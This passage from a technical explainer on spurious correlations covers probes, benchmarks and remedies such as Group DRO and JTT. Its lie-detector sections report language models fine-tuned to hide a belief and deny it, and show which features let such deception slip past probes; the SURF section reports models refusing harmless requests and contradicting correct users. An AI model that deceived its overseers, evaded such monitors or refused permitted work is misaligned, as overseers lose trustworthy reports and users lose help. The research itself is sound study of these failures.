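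A control experiment weakens the result for complete correlation. The researchers trained other networks on the upper digits alone, so they never saw the lower pictures until the last layer was retrained. These networks scored 92.5% on the lower digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. For clothing and vehicles, the networks trained on the full images did about equally well under complete correlation. General-purpose visual features could therefore explain those results, and only the lower digits give clear evidence that a network learned the feature it did not rely on. When 1% or 5% of the training images broke the correlation, the networks represented the lower picture well in all three datasets. These results fit Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training can suppress one of two completely correlated features.

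The last layer isn't always the main cause of a model's preference for a feature. On images whose shape and texture conflict, an ImageNet network chose by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on repainted pictures raised this only to 34.0%, compared with 81% for a network trained entirely on such pictures. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that last-layer retraining on medical data could improve worst-group accuracy, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

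### Changing the activations

To test whether a network uses a feature, an investigator can change its activations and see whether the answer changes. Let h be the activations in the last hidden layer and w the output weights, so that the score is w · h. If v is the direction that a probe has found for smiling, adding δv to the activations changes the score by

w · (h + δv) − w · h = δ(w · v).

If w · v is zero, moving along v does not change the answer, however accurately the probe reads that direction. Earlier layers have no such simple formula, so the investigator makes the change, runs the rest of the network and compares the outputs with and without it.

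One can also copy activations from one input to another. For example, an investigator could run the network on a smiling face marked SAD and replace the activations in one part of the network with those from an unsmiling face marked SAD. If the answer changes, the network uses something in that part that differs between the two pictures. If it doesn't change, the network may still use the expression through another part.

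Both versions have a weakness. An edit can produce activations that no real input would cause, and the network's response to those may say little about its normal behaviour. The choice of direction matters too. If the investigator finds v by training a probe on completely correlated data, v can combine both features, just as the linear classifier learned a + b in the earlier derivation. Moving along v would then change the smile and the text together. (Editing sparse features, one of the remedies discussed later, depends on the same kind of intervention.)

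### Probes for knowledge

A probe is itself a classifier, so its training data can also fit concepts other than the intended one. This problem has repeatedly affected attempts to detect what a language model knows or whether it is lying.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding a model's knowledge without labelled answers. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. A probe reads the activations for each copy and gives the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two completed statements are true. Training minimises

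(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second pushes one of them towards 0, so that the probe doesn't settle on 50% for both. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can make both terms of the loss zero. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, in any pattern. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term is zero because p⁺ equals 1 − p⁻, and the second is zero because one of the probabilities is always 0. The loss therefore can't distinguish truth from an arbitrary division of the questions. The proof doesn't show that the activations contain such a feature or that training will find a probe for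 it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

One experiment added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, then tested whether each review's sentiment could be recovered from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS and two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data all dropped to 50% accuracy on the reviews, which is chance. The two standard methods predicted the added word instead, and so did CCS from many of its 50 random starting points.

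Next, the researchers added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than represent Alice's beliefs.

In a less artificial version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while the standard methods mostly stayed accurate. Supervised probes, which learn from labelled answers, worked well in all these experiments. But the labels record what people know, which may differ from the knowledge encoded in the model.

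### Probes for lies

Labels can't show whether a model uses truth or another feature if the two are correlated in the labelled data. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. They compared models prompted to lie with models that had learned to lie through fine-tuning. For example, one fine-tuned model learned to assume that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

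A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the fine-tuned models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers accepted, so chance is 0.5. Another probe, which reads the activations while the model answers the question "Did you lie?", dropped from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the selection of cases favoured it.

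These tests differed in both how the models came to lie and what they lied about. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues prompted a model to keep the same secret about the user's gender. The probe with the follow-up question then scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop. The other probe was near chance even when the model was only prompted to keep the secret, so it had failed to transfer to this kind of lie.

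von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the features that such probes follow instead of truth. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as a helpful assistant and some while playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In these data, the prompt alone reveals whether an answer is true, because only the characters give false ones. The researchers therefore also placed the true answers after the character's prompt, so that a probe could no longer use the difference between prompts.

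They then built three conflict tests for features that often accompany truth:

- *Likelihood*: examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable than the true one.
- *Character's belief*: the model plays a character who privately believes something false, but has no instruction to say it.
- *Compliance*: the true answer breaks an instruction and the false one follows it. For instance, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

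The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The score is 1 if the probe ranks every true answer above every false one, 0.5 if it ranks them at random, and 0 if it ranks them all the wrong way round.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
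| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the compliance test, the four older probes mostly ranked the obedient answer above the true one, although all five probes look like good lie detectors with different prompts. A developer who relied on the older probes could miss a falsehood whenever the model was following instructions.

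The new probe also learned from true and false statements, but its training data included questions where the prompt required the wrong answer. These examples break the correlation of truth with compliance and likelihood, so its perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. Its results on the characters are better evidence because it was not trained on any. But von Klinski and colleagues doubt that they have found every competing feature. On another model, Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three conflict tests but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

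These scores also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant, even if the character believes it. Someone who wanted to detect a character's sincere beliefs would reverse many of the labels.

### Searching without a suspect

*Chunky Post-Training* describes a search that doesn't require the investigator to name a feature. The tool, called SURF, starts from a description of unwanted behaviour, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right. It also has a long list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian", which a language model extracted from the training data of Tülu 3, an open model. The search then repeats the following steps:

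1. Choose up to five attributes at random for each new prompt.
2. Have a language model write a prompt with those attributes, typically 360 prompts per round.
3. Collect the tested model's responses.
4. Have another language model score each response from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the unwanted behaviour.
5. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
6. Give each attribute a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it, and choose attributes in proportion to these weights in the next round.

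Suppose the search has kept two prompts. One scored 90 and has the attributes "arithmetic" and "yes-or-no question", and the other scored 60 and has "arithmetic" and "in Russian". Each attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the prompts that have it, which gives 150 for arithmetic, 90 for yes-or-no questions and 60 for Russian. The next round therefore draws them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A search usually settles within 5 to 15 rounds. The researchers ran about 15 searches in parallel because each tends to end up in a different area.

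The search covered Tülu 3 and six commercial models from late 2025, and it targeted five behaviours: using code inappropriately, using detached analysis inappropriately, using mathematics inappropriately, contradicting a user who was right, and refusing a harmless request. The table gives the percentage of 75 final search outputs in which the model showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
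|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Analysis | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Contradiction | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

These percentages come from prompts that the search selected because they caused failures, so they do not mean that Claude Haiku 4.5 refuses every harmless request or contradicts half of its users. A low percentage could mean either that the behaviour is rare or that the search missed it.

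The failures often recurred when the researchers rewrote the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version. Except in mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent. Adding the instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models greatly reduced the failures, which is another reason not to read the table as a measure of ordinary use.

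Finding a failure doesn't identify the feature behind it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly denied that 5 + 8 = 13, researchers tried many similar sums and wordings. The model answered no 20 out of 20 times when asked "Is 2+5=7?" or "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but 0 out of 20 times when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "2+5=7?". It also tended to accept sums of two equal numbers. The researchers found no clear rule in the wording that explained all these results.

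### Tracing a failure to its data

If the training data are public, an investigator can look for the feature there. The tool TURF starts with a prompt and a bad response. One language model describes the response without being told what is wrong with it, and another picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure. TURF then retrieves the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data and counts how many of their prompts share each attribute of the failing prompt. The attribute with the highest count is the suspected cause.

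Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. TURF found elaborate, formal language in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one collection of coding problems.

A high count of code responses that follow formal prompts can still be misleading, because a model could learn the shortcut only if formal prompts are also more likely than others to lead to code. If formal language were equally common in the rest of the data, the count would be high but formality would not help predict code. The figures for "elucidate" rule out this possibility for that one word.

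Retraining provides a stronger test. Tülu 3's training data include about 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The trained model also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers trained new models, varying the number of corrections and the number of added examples that accept true claims. Removing corrections or adding examples that accept true claims made the models less likely to reject true claims, and they still rejected more than 90% of false ones. These experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, without the reinforcement learning that usually follows.

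Once investigators suspect that a model uses a particular feature, they can check by editing prompts, which takes less computation than retraining. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics collections, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other mathematics data. Most responses in that collection use a Python tool for algebra, which the finished model doesn't have. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics questions, without changing their meaning, made the model try to use the tool 50% more often and lowered its accuracy, because it often invented the tool's output.

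An edit like this could make the questions harder, so a similar experiment included a control. The researchers rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for one-word answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model with different training data, changed little on the same questions, so the drop probably came from what Tülu 3 had learned rather than from the new wording.

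## How are benchmarks for feature choice built, and what do their scores mean?

Editing inputs or activations can show which feature a particular model uses. To compare training methods, researchers also need a shared task and way of scoring it. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a metric that ranks methods.

The designer of a benchmark for feature choice decides whether the labelled data includes any conflict cases, and whether the features are artificial, like a printed word, or natural, like hair colour. A designer who also supplies unlabelled target data has to set its mix rate. The score can measure how well a method learns one intended concept, or how well it recovers every concept that fits the labels.

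| Benchmark | Inputs | Correlation in labelled data | Unlabelled target data | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HappyFaces | Faces with a printed word | Complete | Yes, at various mix rates | Accuracy on both concepts |
| human_age | Faces with a printed word | Complete | Yes, at a mix rate of 50% | Accuracy on age |
| Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI | Birds on backgrounds, celebrities, pairs of sentences | Incomplete | Not in the original tasks | Accuracy in the worst group |
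| "-CC" versions of these three | The same | Complete | Yes | Worst group, or both concepts |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | Computer-generated dogs | Incomplete | No | Accuracy on new combinations of breed and background |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | Computer-generated dogs | Complete between pairs of breeds and pairs of backgrounds | No | The same |

WCST-ML and MNIST-CIFAR, from the earlier experiments on images, use artificial features that are completely correlated. Both are meant to show which features networks prefer, while the benchmarks in the table mostly test remedies.

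### HappyFaces

Aligned AI, a company that works on concept extrapolation, released HappyFaces in 2022 and explained it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled set, expression and word always agree, as in the opening example. The unlabelled set includes all four combinations of expression and word but does not mark which one each picture shows. The validation set contains equal numbers of all four, and Aligned AI kept back a test set with a similar mix.

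A method trains on the labelled and unlabelled sets and must produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. Neither concept counts as the intended one.

Aligned AI considers a method more impressive the fewer conflict cases it needs, and would ultimately like one that needs only a single ambiguous picture. It set two targets:

- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test pictures right;
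- the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, which is the area under the performance curve, scaled so that a perfect method scores 1.

Aligned AI compared two versions of its own method with Lee and colleagues' DivDis algorithm, which trains several classifiers to make statistically independent predictions. The best results were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an area of 0.903. Aligned AI gave the DivDis results only as a curve. It notes that DivDis tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50%, which is outside the range the area score covers, so this score favours methods designed for low mix rates.

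### Why a useless method scores 0.75

Aligned AI warns that "mostly random behaviour" can achieve 0.75 on HappyFaces. For example, a method that returns two identical text readers averages 75% on the balanced validation set, because one scores 100% as the text classifier and the other scores 50% as the expression classifier. Two identical expression readers also average 75%. Two classifiers that label the matching pictures correctly and guess on the conflict cases have the same average, but each scores 75% on its own concept.

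All three results follow from one formula. Assume that both classifiers are right on every matching picture, which make up half the validation set. Let R be the share of conflict cases on which both classifiers are right, and W the share on which both are wrong. Then

average score = 0.75 + 0.25 · (R − W).

If the two classifiers give the same answer on a conflict case, exactly one of them is right, so the picture contributes half a point. A method can therefore beat 0.75 only if its classifiers disagree on some conflict cases and, when they do, are both right more often than both wrong.

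Under the same assumption, a score of 0.925 means that R − W is 0.7, so the method separated the concepts on most conflict cases, but not all. The area of 0.903 is about 61% of the way from the floor to a perfect score.

An average of 0.925 could also come from 100% on text and 85% on expression, but the 90% threshold excludes this because it applies to each classifier separately. The threshold still allows uneven results within one classifier, such as 100% in three of the four combinations and 70% in the fourth.

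### A contest with a harder feature

EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023) was a contest that used a similar dataset, human_age. Each picture shows a young or old person with the word "young" or "old" printed on it. The word matches the person's age in all 20,000 labelled pictures and in half of the roughly 70,000 unlabelled ones. EffiSciences' announcement of the contest, *New hackathon*, names HappyFaces as the inspiration.

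Only accuracy on age counted. Contestants could submit several sets of answers and see how each one scored, so the leaderboard supplied the information missing from the training data. A contestant with one model that read the text and another that judged age could submit answers from both and keep whichever scored higher.

EffiSciences reports that DivDis reached 97% on an easier version with hair colour instead of age, but 64% on human_age, after training on a subset of the data. A model that read only the text would score 50%. If DivDis correctly labelled every picture whose text matched the person's age, a score of 64% means it followed age in 28% of the pictures where the two conflicted. A method can do very well with one pair of features and fail with another, even when the correlation, mix rate and printed words are much the same.

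### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

These three benchmarks are older than HappyFaces, and their labelled data contain some conflict cases. Lee and colleagues describe all three.

Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures. In 3,498 of them a landbird is on land, and in 1,057 a waterbird is on water. The conflict cases are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, 5% of the total. (Lee and colleagues' own list exchanges the two kinds of bird, but landbirds are the majority.)

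CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs, each labelled for 40 attributes. In the usual task, hair colour is the intended concept and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men are the rarest group.

MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so these negation words are the spurious feature. Dividing the pairs by label and by whether they contain a negation word gives six groups. The smallest has 1,521 pairs, in which the second sentence contains a negation word and follows from the first.

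The usual score for all three is worst-group accuracy. A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 4,555 of the Waterbirds training pictures, or 95%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. The score is noisy because it depends on a single group, which may be small. It also requires test data labelled for both the spurious feature and the intended concept.

Lee and colleagues made the correlation complete by deleting the conflict cases from the labelled data. They used the original validation pictures, without labels, as target data, and added "-CC" to the names of these versions. For CelebA-CC they used four new pairs of attributes. The table compares the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, of standard training, DivDis and Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high error.

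| Task (intended concept and spurious feature) | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC (bird, background) | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA-CC (open mouth, lipstick) | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA-CC (attractive, smiling) | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA-CC (wavy hair, high cheekbones) | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA-CC (heavy make-up, big lips) | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
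| MultiNLI-CC (relation between sentences, negation) | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

On MultiNLI-CC, Group DRO and DivDis had nearly the same average accuracy, 79.1% and 79.9%. Only the worst group shows how differently they behaved.

However, the methods did not receive the same information. Group DRO had no conflict cases to give weight to, while DivDis had the unlabelled target data and 16 target labels for choosing between its two classifiers. Lee and colleagues call the older methods a naive point of comparison. Standard training still did better than DivDis on wavy hair, so complete correlation doesn't always harm standard training much.

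Even the baseline varies between studies. Standard training scored 7.0% on Waterbirds-CC but 38.4% in a study by Kirichenko and colleagues, who also trained on Waterbirds pictures with complete correlation. A method that scores 30 points above the first baseline might therefore be no improvement on the second.

The two papers' scores on "CelebA-CC" come from different tasks with the same name. In Daniels and colleagues' version, the concepts are hair colour and gender, and the labelled set has only blond women and dark-haired men. They also merged two of the MultiNLI labels to make that task binary.

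### Spawrious

By 2023 the older image benchmarks had become fairly easy. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) notes that Group DRO already had a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on Waterbirds, and that simply balancing the classes removes most of the difficulty of Waterbirds and CelebA. The researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a harder set of 152,064 pictures, which show four dog breeds against six backgrounds. A second model captioned each picture, and the researchers discarded those whose captions didn't mention a dog.

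In the one-to-one tasks, each breed has its own usual background. In the many-to-many tasks, a pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. The easiest version of each looks like this:

| Breed | One-to-one: training | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: training | Many-to-many: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Desert, sometimes beach | Dirt | Dirt or jungle | Snow or beach |
| Dachshund | Jungle, sometimes beach | Snow | Dirt or jungle | Snow or beach |
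| Labrador | Dirt, sometimes beach | Desert | Snow or beach | Dirt or jungle |
| Corgi | Snow, sometimes beach | Jungle | Snow or beach | Dirt or jungle |

The one-to-one training data are split into two environments. Each breed's usual background appears in 97% of its pictures in one environment and 87% in the other. All four breeds also appear on the beach, so the network has some examples where only the dog indicates the breed. Each test picture has a background that was paired with a different breed in training, so a classifier that used only the background would score 0%.

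In the subtler many-to-many correlation, a dirt or jungle background narrows the dog to a bulldog or a dachshund. A network can use the background to choose the pair of breeds and the dog's appearance to choose between them. This rule classifies every training picture correctly but gets every test picture wrong. The pairing holds in both training environments, so methods that look for correlations that change between environments give no basis for rejecting it.

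Lynch and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. With standard training, its accuracy on the easy, medium and hard tasks was 72.2%, 69.9% and 65.7% in the one-to-one setting, and 72.5%, 51.4% and 47.0% in the many-to-many setting. The best method, MMD-AAE, averaged 71.9% over all six tasks, compared with 63.1% for standard training. It makes the model's internal features more alike across environments. With the larger ResNet-50, no method exceeded 70% on the hardest task.

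Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by trial rather than from theory. They tried various combinations of breeds and backgrounds and graded them by how well standard training did. "Hard" therefore means hard for a network trained in the standard way, which may put standard training at a slight disadvantage when it is compared with other methods.

### Cropping and clustering

HappyFaces has a loophole if the word is always in the same part of the picture, because a solver could crop the images and train one classifier on the word and another on the face. A reply in the discussion of *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* asked people not to cheat in this way, because cropping relies on the solver's own knowledge of the features.

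One commenter replied that a customer buying a safety product would want it to include such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers who know their field, but it had intended the benchmark as a simplified model of a tool that monitors a deployed system and helps those engineers when correlated features unexpectedly diverge. That purpose would justify the rule against cropping, because nobody can crop out a feature they haven't thought of. But the rule is hard to enforce. A reader of the human_age announcement asked whether picking out the parts of a pretrained network that respond to faces rather than text would count as labelling by hand.

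The same commenter argued that HappyFaces is a clustering problem. A solver could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups and use the labelled set to identify the two where word and expression agree. That leaves groups C and D. One classifier labels C happy and D sad, and the other does the reverse.

This would work if the four groups were easy to find, but a solver has to know in advance that there are four. At a mix rate of 10%, C and D each contain about 5% of the pictures, and an ordinary clustering algorithm might group the faces by gender or pose instead. The commenter accepted that the simple version would probably not win, because it ignores the labels when forming the groups.

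Clustering also becomes much less useful with more features. With two binary features, two of the four groups are missing from the labelled data. A solver could label them in four ways, two of which follow a single feature, either the expression or the word. With three binary features, six of the eight groups are missing, and only three of the 64 possible labellings follow a single feature.

### Tuning with labels the method should not have

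Most methods have settings, such as the weight of a penalty. Researchers usually choose these by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data. If they judge by worst-group accuracy, they use labels for both the intended and the spurious feature, even when the method is supposed to work without them.

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with published results for three methods that give more weight to difficult training examples. The table shows how much worst-group test accuracy, in per cent, depends on whether the researchers chose the settings by worst-group or average validation accuracy.

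| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 85.6 | 81.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |

JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA halves when its settings are tuned without group labels. Blond men are so rare that a setting which fails on them barely changes average accuracy, so the failure is hard to detect from the average. DivDis depends much less on how its settings are chosen, although on CelebA it was clearly worse than JTT and LfF at their best.

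Even the "average" columns use labelled target data, which may not be available when features are completely correlated. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out source data was a good guide for choosing DivDis's settings. Daniels and colleagues instead choose settings for their method, ACE, using a loss computed on both labelled source data and unlabelled target data. ACE trains classifiers to disagree confidently on the target examples where they already disagree most.

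ACE also needs a lower bound on the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues propose a rule for finding one from unlabelled data, but they set its threshold knowing the true mix rates and test results, and they acknowledge that it is somewhat ad hoc. They also used test labels to decide which classifier to score on which concept. This matters less, because a user with two good candidates could make the same decision with very few labels.

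A secret test set stops a solver from fitting the particular pictures in the HappyFaces validation set. It doesn't solve the problem, though, because settings that separate faces from words on those pictures will probably also separate them on the test set.

### Two tidy features

Most of these benchmarks have two known features that compete. Real data can contain many overlapping features, including some that nobody has identified. There is little evidence that success on these simpler tasks carries over to real data.

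Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain. They measured how well classifiers recognised a collapsed lung in patients without a drain, using a score that is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Standard training scored 0.717 and DivDis 0.737. This improvement is small compared with the 75 points that DivDis gained on Waterbirds-CC. Part of the difference between the two gains may be due to the data, since some of the X-rays already break the correlation between drains and collapsed lungs.

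Adding features also makes the task harder. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on small collages of four pictures, where each picture predicted the label perfectly. With four classifiers, DivDis recovered the handwritten digit with 99.4% accuracy, but the CIFAR photograph with only 53.4%. Chance is 50%, and a reference model reached 68.7% on the photograph.

Models that do better on source data usually do better on target data too, so some researchers doubt that harmful spurious correlations are common in natural data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) argues that this pattern often comes from averaging over very different target examples. Its search method found coherent subsets of widely used benchmarks in which the pattern did not hold. A more natural benchmark may therefore contain suitable conflict cases, but its designer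 has to find them.

### When benchmarks disagree

These benchmarks can rank methods in quite different orders, which suggests that they don't measure one general ability. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* found that, across many methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only mildly correlated with worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Methods that did better on Waterbirds tended to do worse on NICO++, a collection of natural photographs. Saturation doesn't explain this negative correlation, because scores were about equally spread on these two benchmarks, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points.

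The ranking of methods can change with the target data, even within one benchmark. Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% on six tasks with complete correlation. DivDis did best at 50%, and D-BAT, which pushes its classifiers to disagree as much as possible, did best at 100%. ACE with an assumed minimum mix rate of 10% beat the others when the true rate was 10%. With an assumed minimum of 50%, it led at true rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* also concludes that the best algorithm depends on the unlabelled data. It found that the second-best algorithm could score up to 20 percentage points lower on tasks including Waterbirds, and that training more classifiers did not help.

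A single mix rate can also hide an imbalance among the conflict cases. In Daniels and colleagues' CelebA-CC, dark-haired women outnumber blond men 49 to 1 in these cases. At a mix rate of 10%, only about 0.2% of the target pictures show blond men, so a method could misclassify all of them with almost no effect on its average accuracy.

### Use and results in 2025 and 2026

HappyFaces seems to have fallen out of use. Aligned AI later tried a variant with red and blue bars instead of words. *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly doing what a human wants* reports that ACE separated the bars from the expressions, but gives no score. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman worked on both HappyFaces and the 2025 ACE paper, but that paper's datasets don't include HappyFaces. The 2022 figures therefore appear to be the latest.

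Waterbirds and CelebA are still used, for example in Lim and colleagues' 2026 work on the neural tangent kernel. Daniels and colleagues used the original Waterbirds, with 5% conflict cases, to compare methods that learn two classifiers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the number after ACE is its assumed minimum mix rate.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
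|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE 0.5 and DivDis are too close to separate by worst-group accuracy, given how much the results varied between runs. ACE was clearly better at recovering the background, with 90.7% accuracy against 72.9% for DivDis, a difference that a benchmark scoring only the intended concept would not have measured.

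The best worst-group accuracy in this comparison, 70.9%, is well below the 90.5% that Group DRO reached years earlier. But Group DRO learns from labels for both bird and background, while ACE had labels only for the bird. DivDis scored 67.7% here and 85.6% in Lee and colleagues' paper, where they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy.

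## How can extra labels, instructions or edits steer a model to the intended feature?

Group DRO did better than ACE on Waterbirds, helped by labels for the background as well as the bird. Any method that steers a single model to the intended feature needs information that the ordinary labels lack. A developer can supply it by labelling examples where the features conflict, putting an instruction in the prompt, or judging which features inside the model are relevant.

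### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) needs a label for the spurious feature on every training example. These labels divide the data into groups, such as waterbirds on land. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group has little influence. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

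minimise over f: max over g of L_g(f),

where L_g(f) is the average loss of model f on group g. Their algorithm gives every group an equal weight at first and then repeats three steps:

1. Take a training example from one group and compute the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the model to reduce the loss on this example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

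Suppose there are four groups, η is 0.5, and the loss is 0.1 in three groups and 2 in the fourth. After one example from each group, the fourth group's weight rises from 25% to about 46%, so training concentrates on the group with the highest loss.

This can fail if a large network memorises the few waterbirds on land. Its training loss is then almost zero in every group, so reweighting the losses has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop training early or penalise large weights much more strongly than usual. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

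| | Standard, full training | Group DRO, full training | Standard, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Early stopping made standard training worse on the two image datasets, because when a network can't fit every example, the rare ones are the first it gets wrong. With group DRO, the network loses some accuracy on the common groups instead.

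A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. In a separate comparison, this method scored 88.0% on Waterbirds, against 91.4% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, slightly below standard training. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasized the rare group in MultiNLI.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling the spurious feature in a whole training set is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid most of this work by using a first model's mistakes to find likely conflict cases. Their method (JTT) has four steps:

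1. Train a model in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Add extra copies of these examples to the training set.
4. Train a second model on the enlarged set.

The method relies on the first model learning the spurious feature before it memorises the exceptions. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the misclassified examples, compared with 1.2% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA.

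Part of the gain came from balancing the labels rather than from breaking the correlation. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so the first model also misclassified many waterbirds on water. When Liu and colleagues removed those pictures from the set of mistakes, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

Tuning JTT still requires a small number of labels for the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, 119 validation images with these labels were enough, but worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many. Someone also has to know which feature to label.

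### No conflict cases

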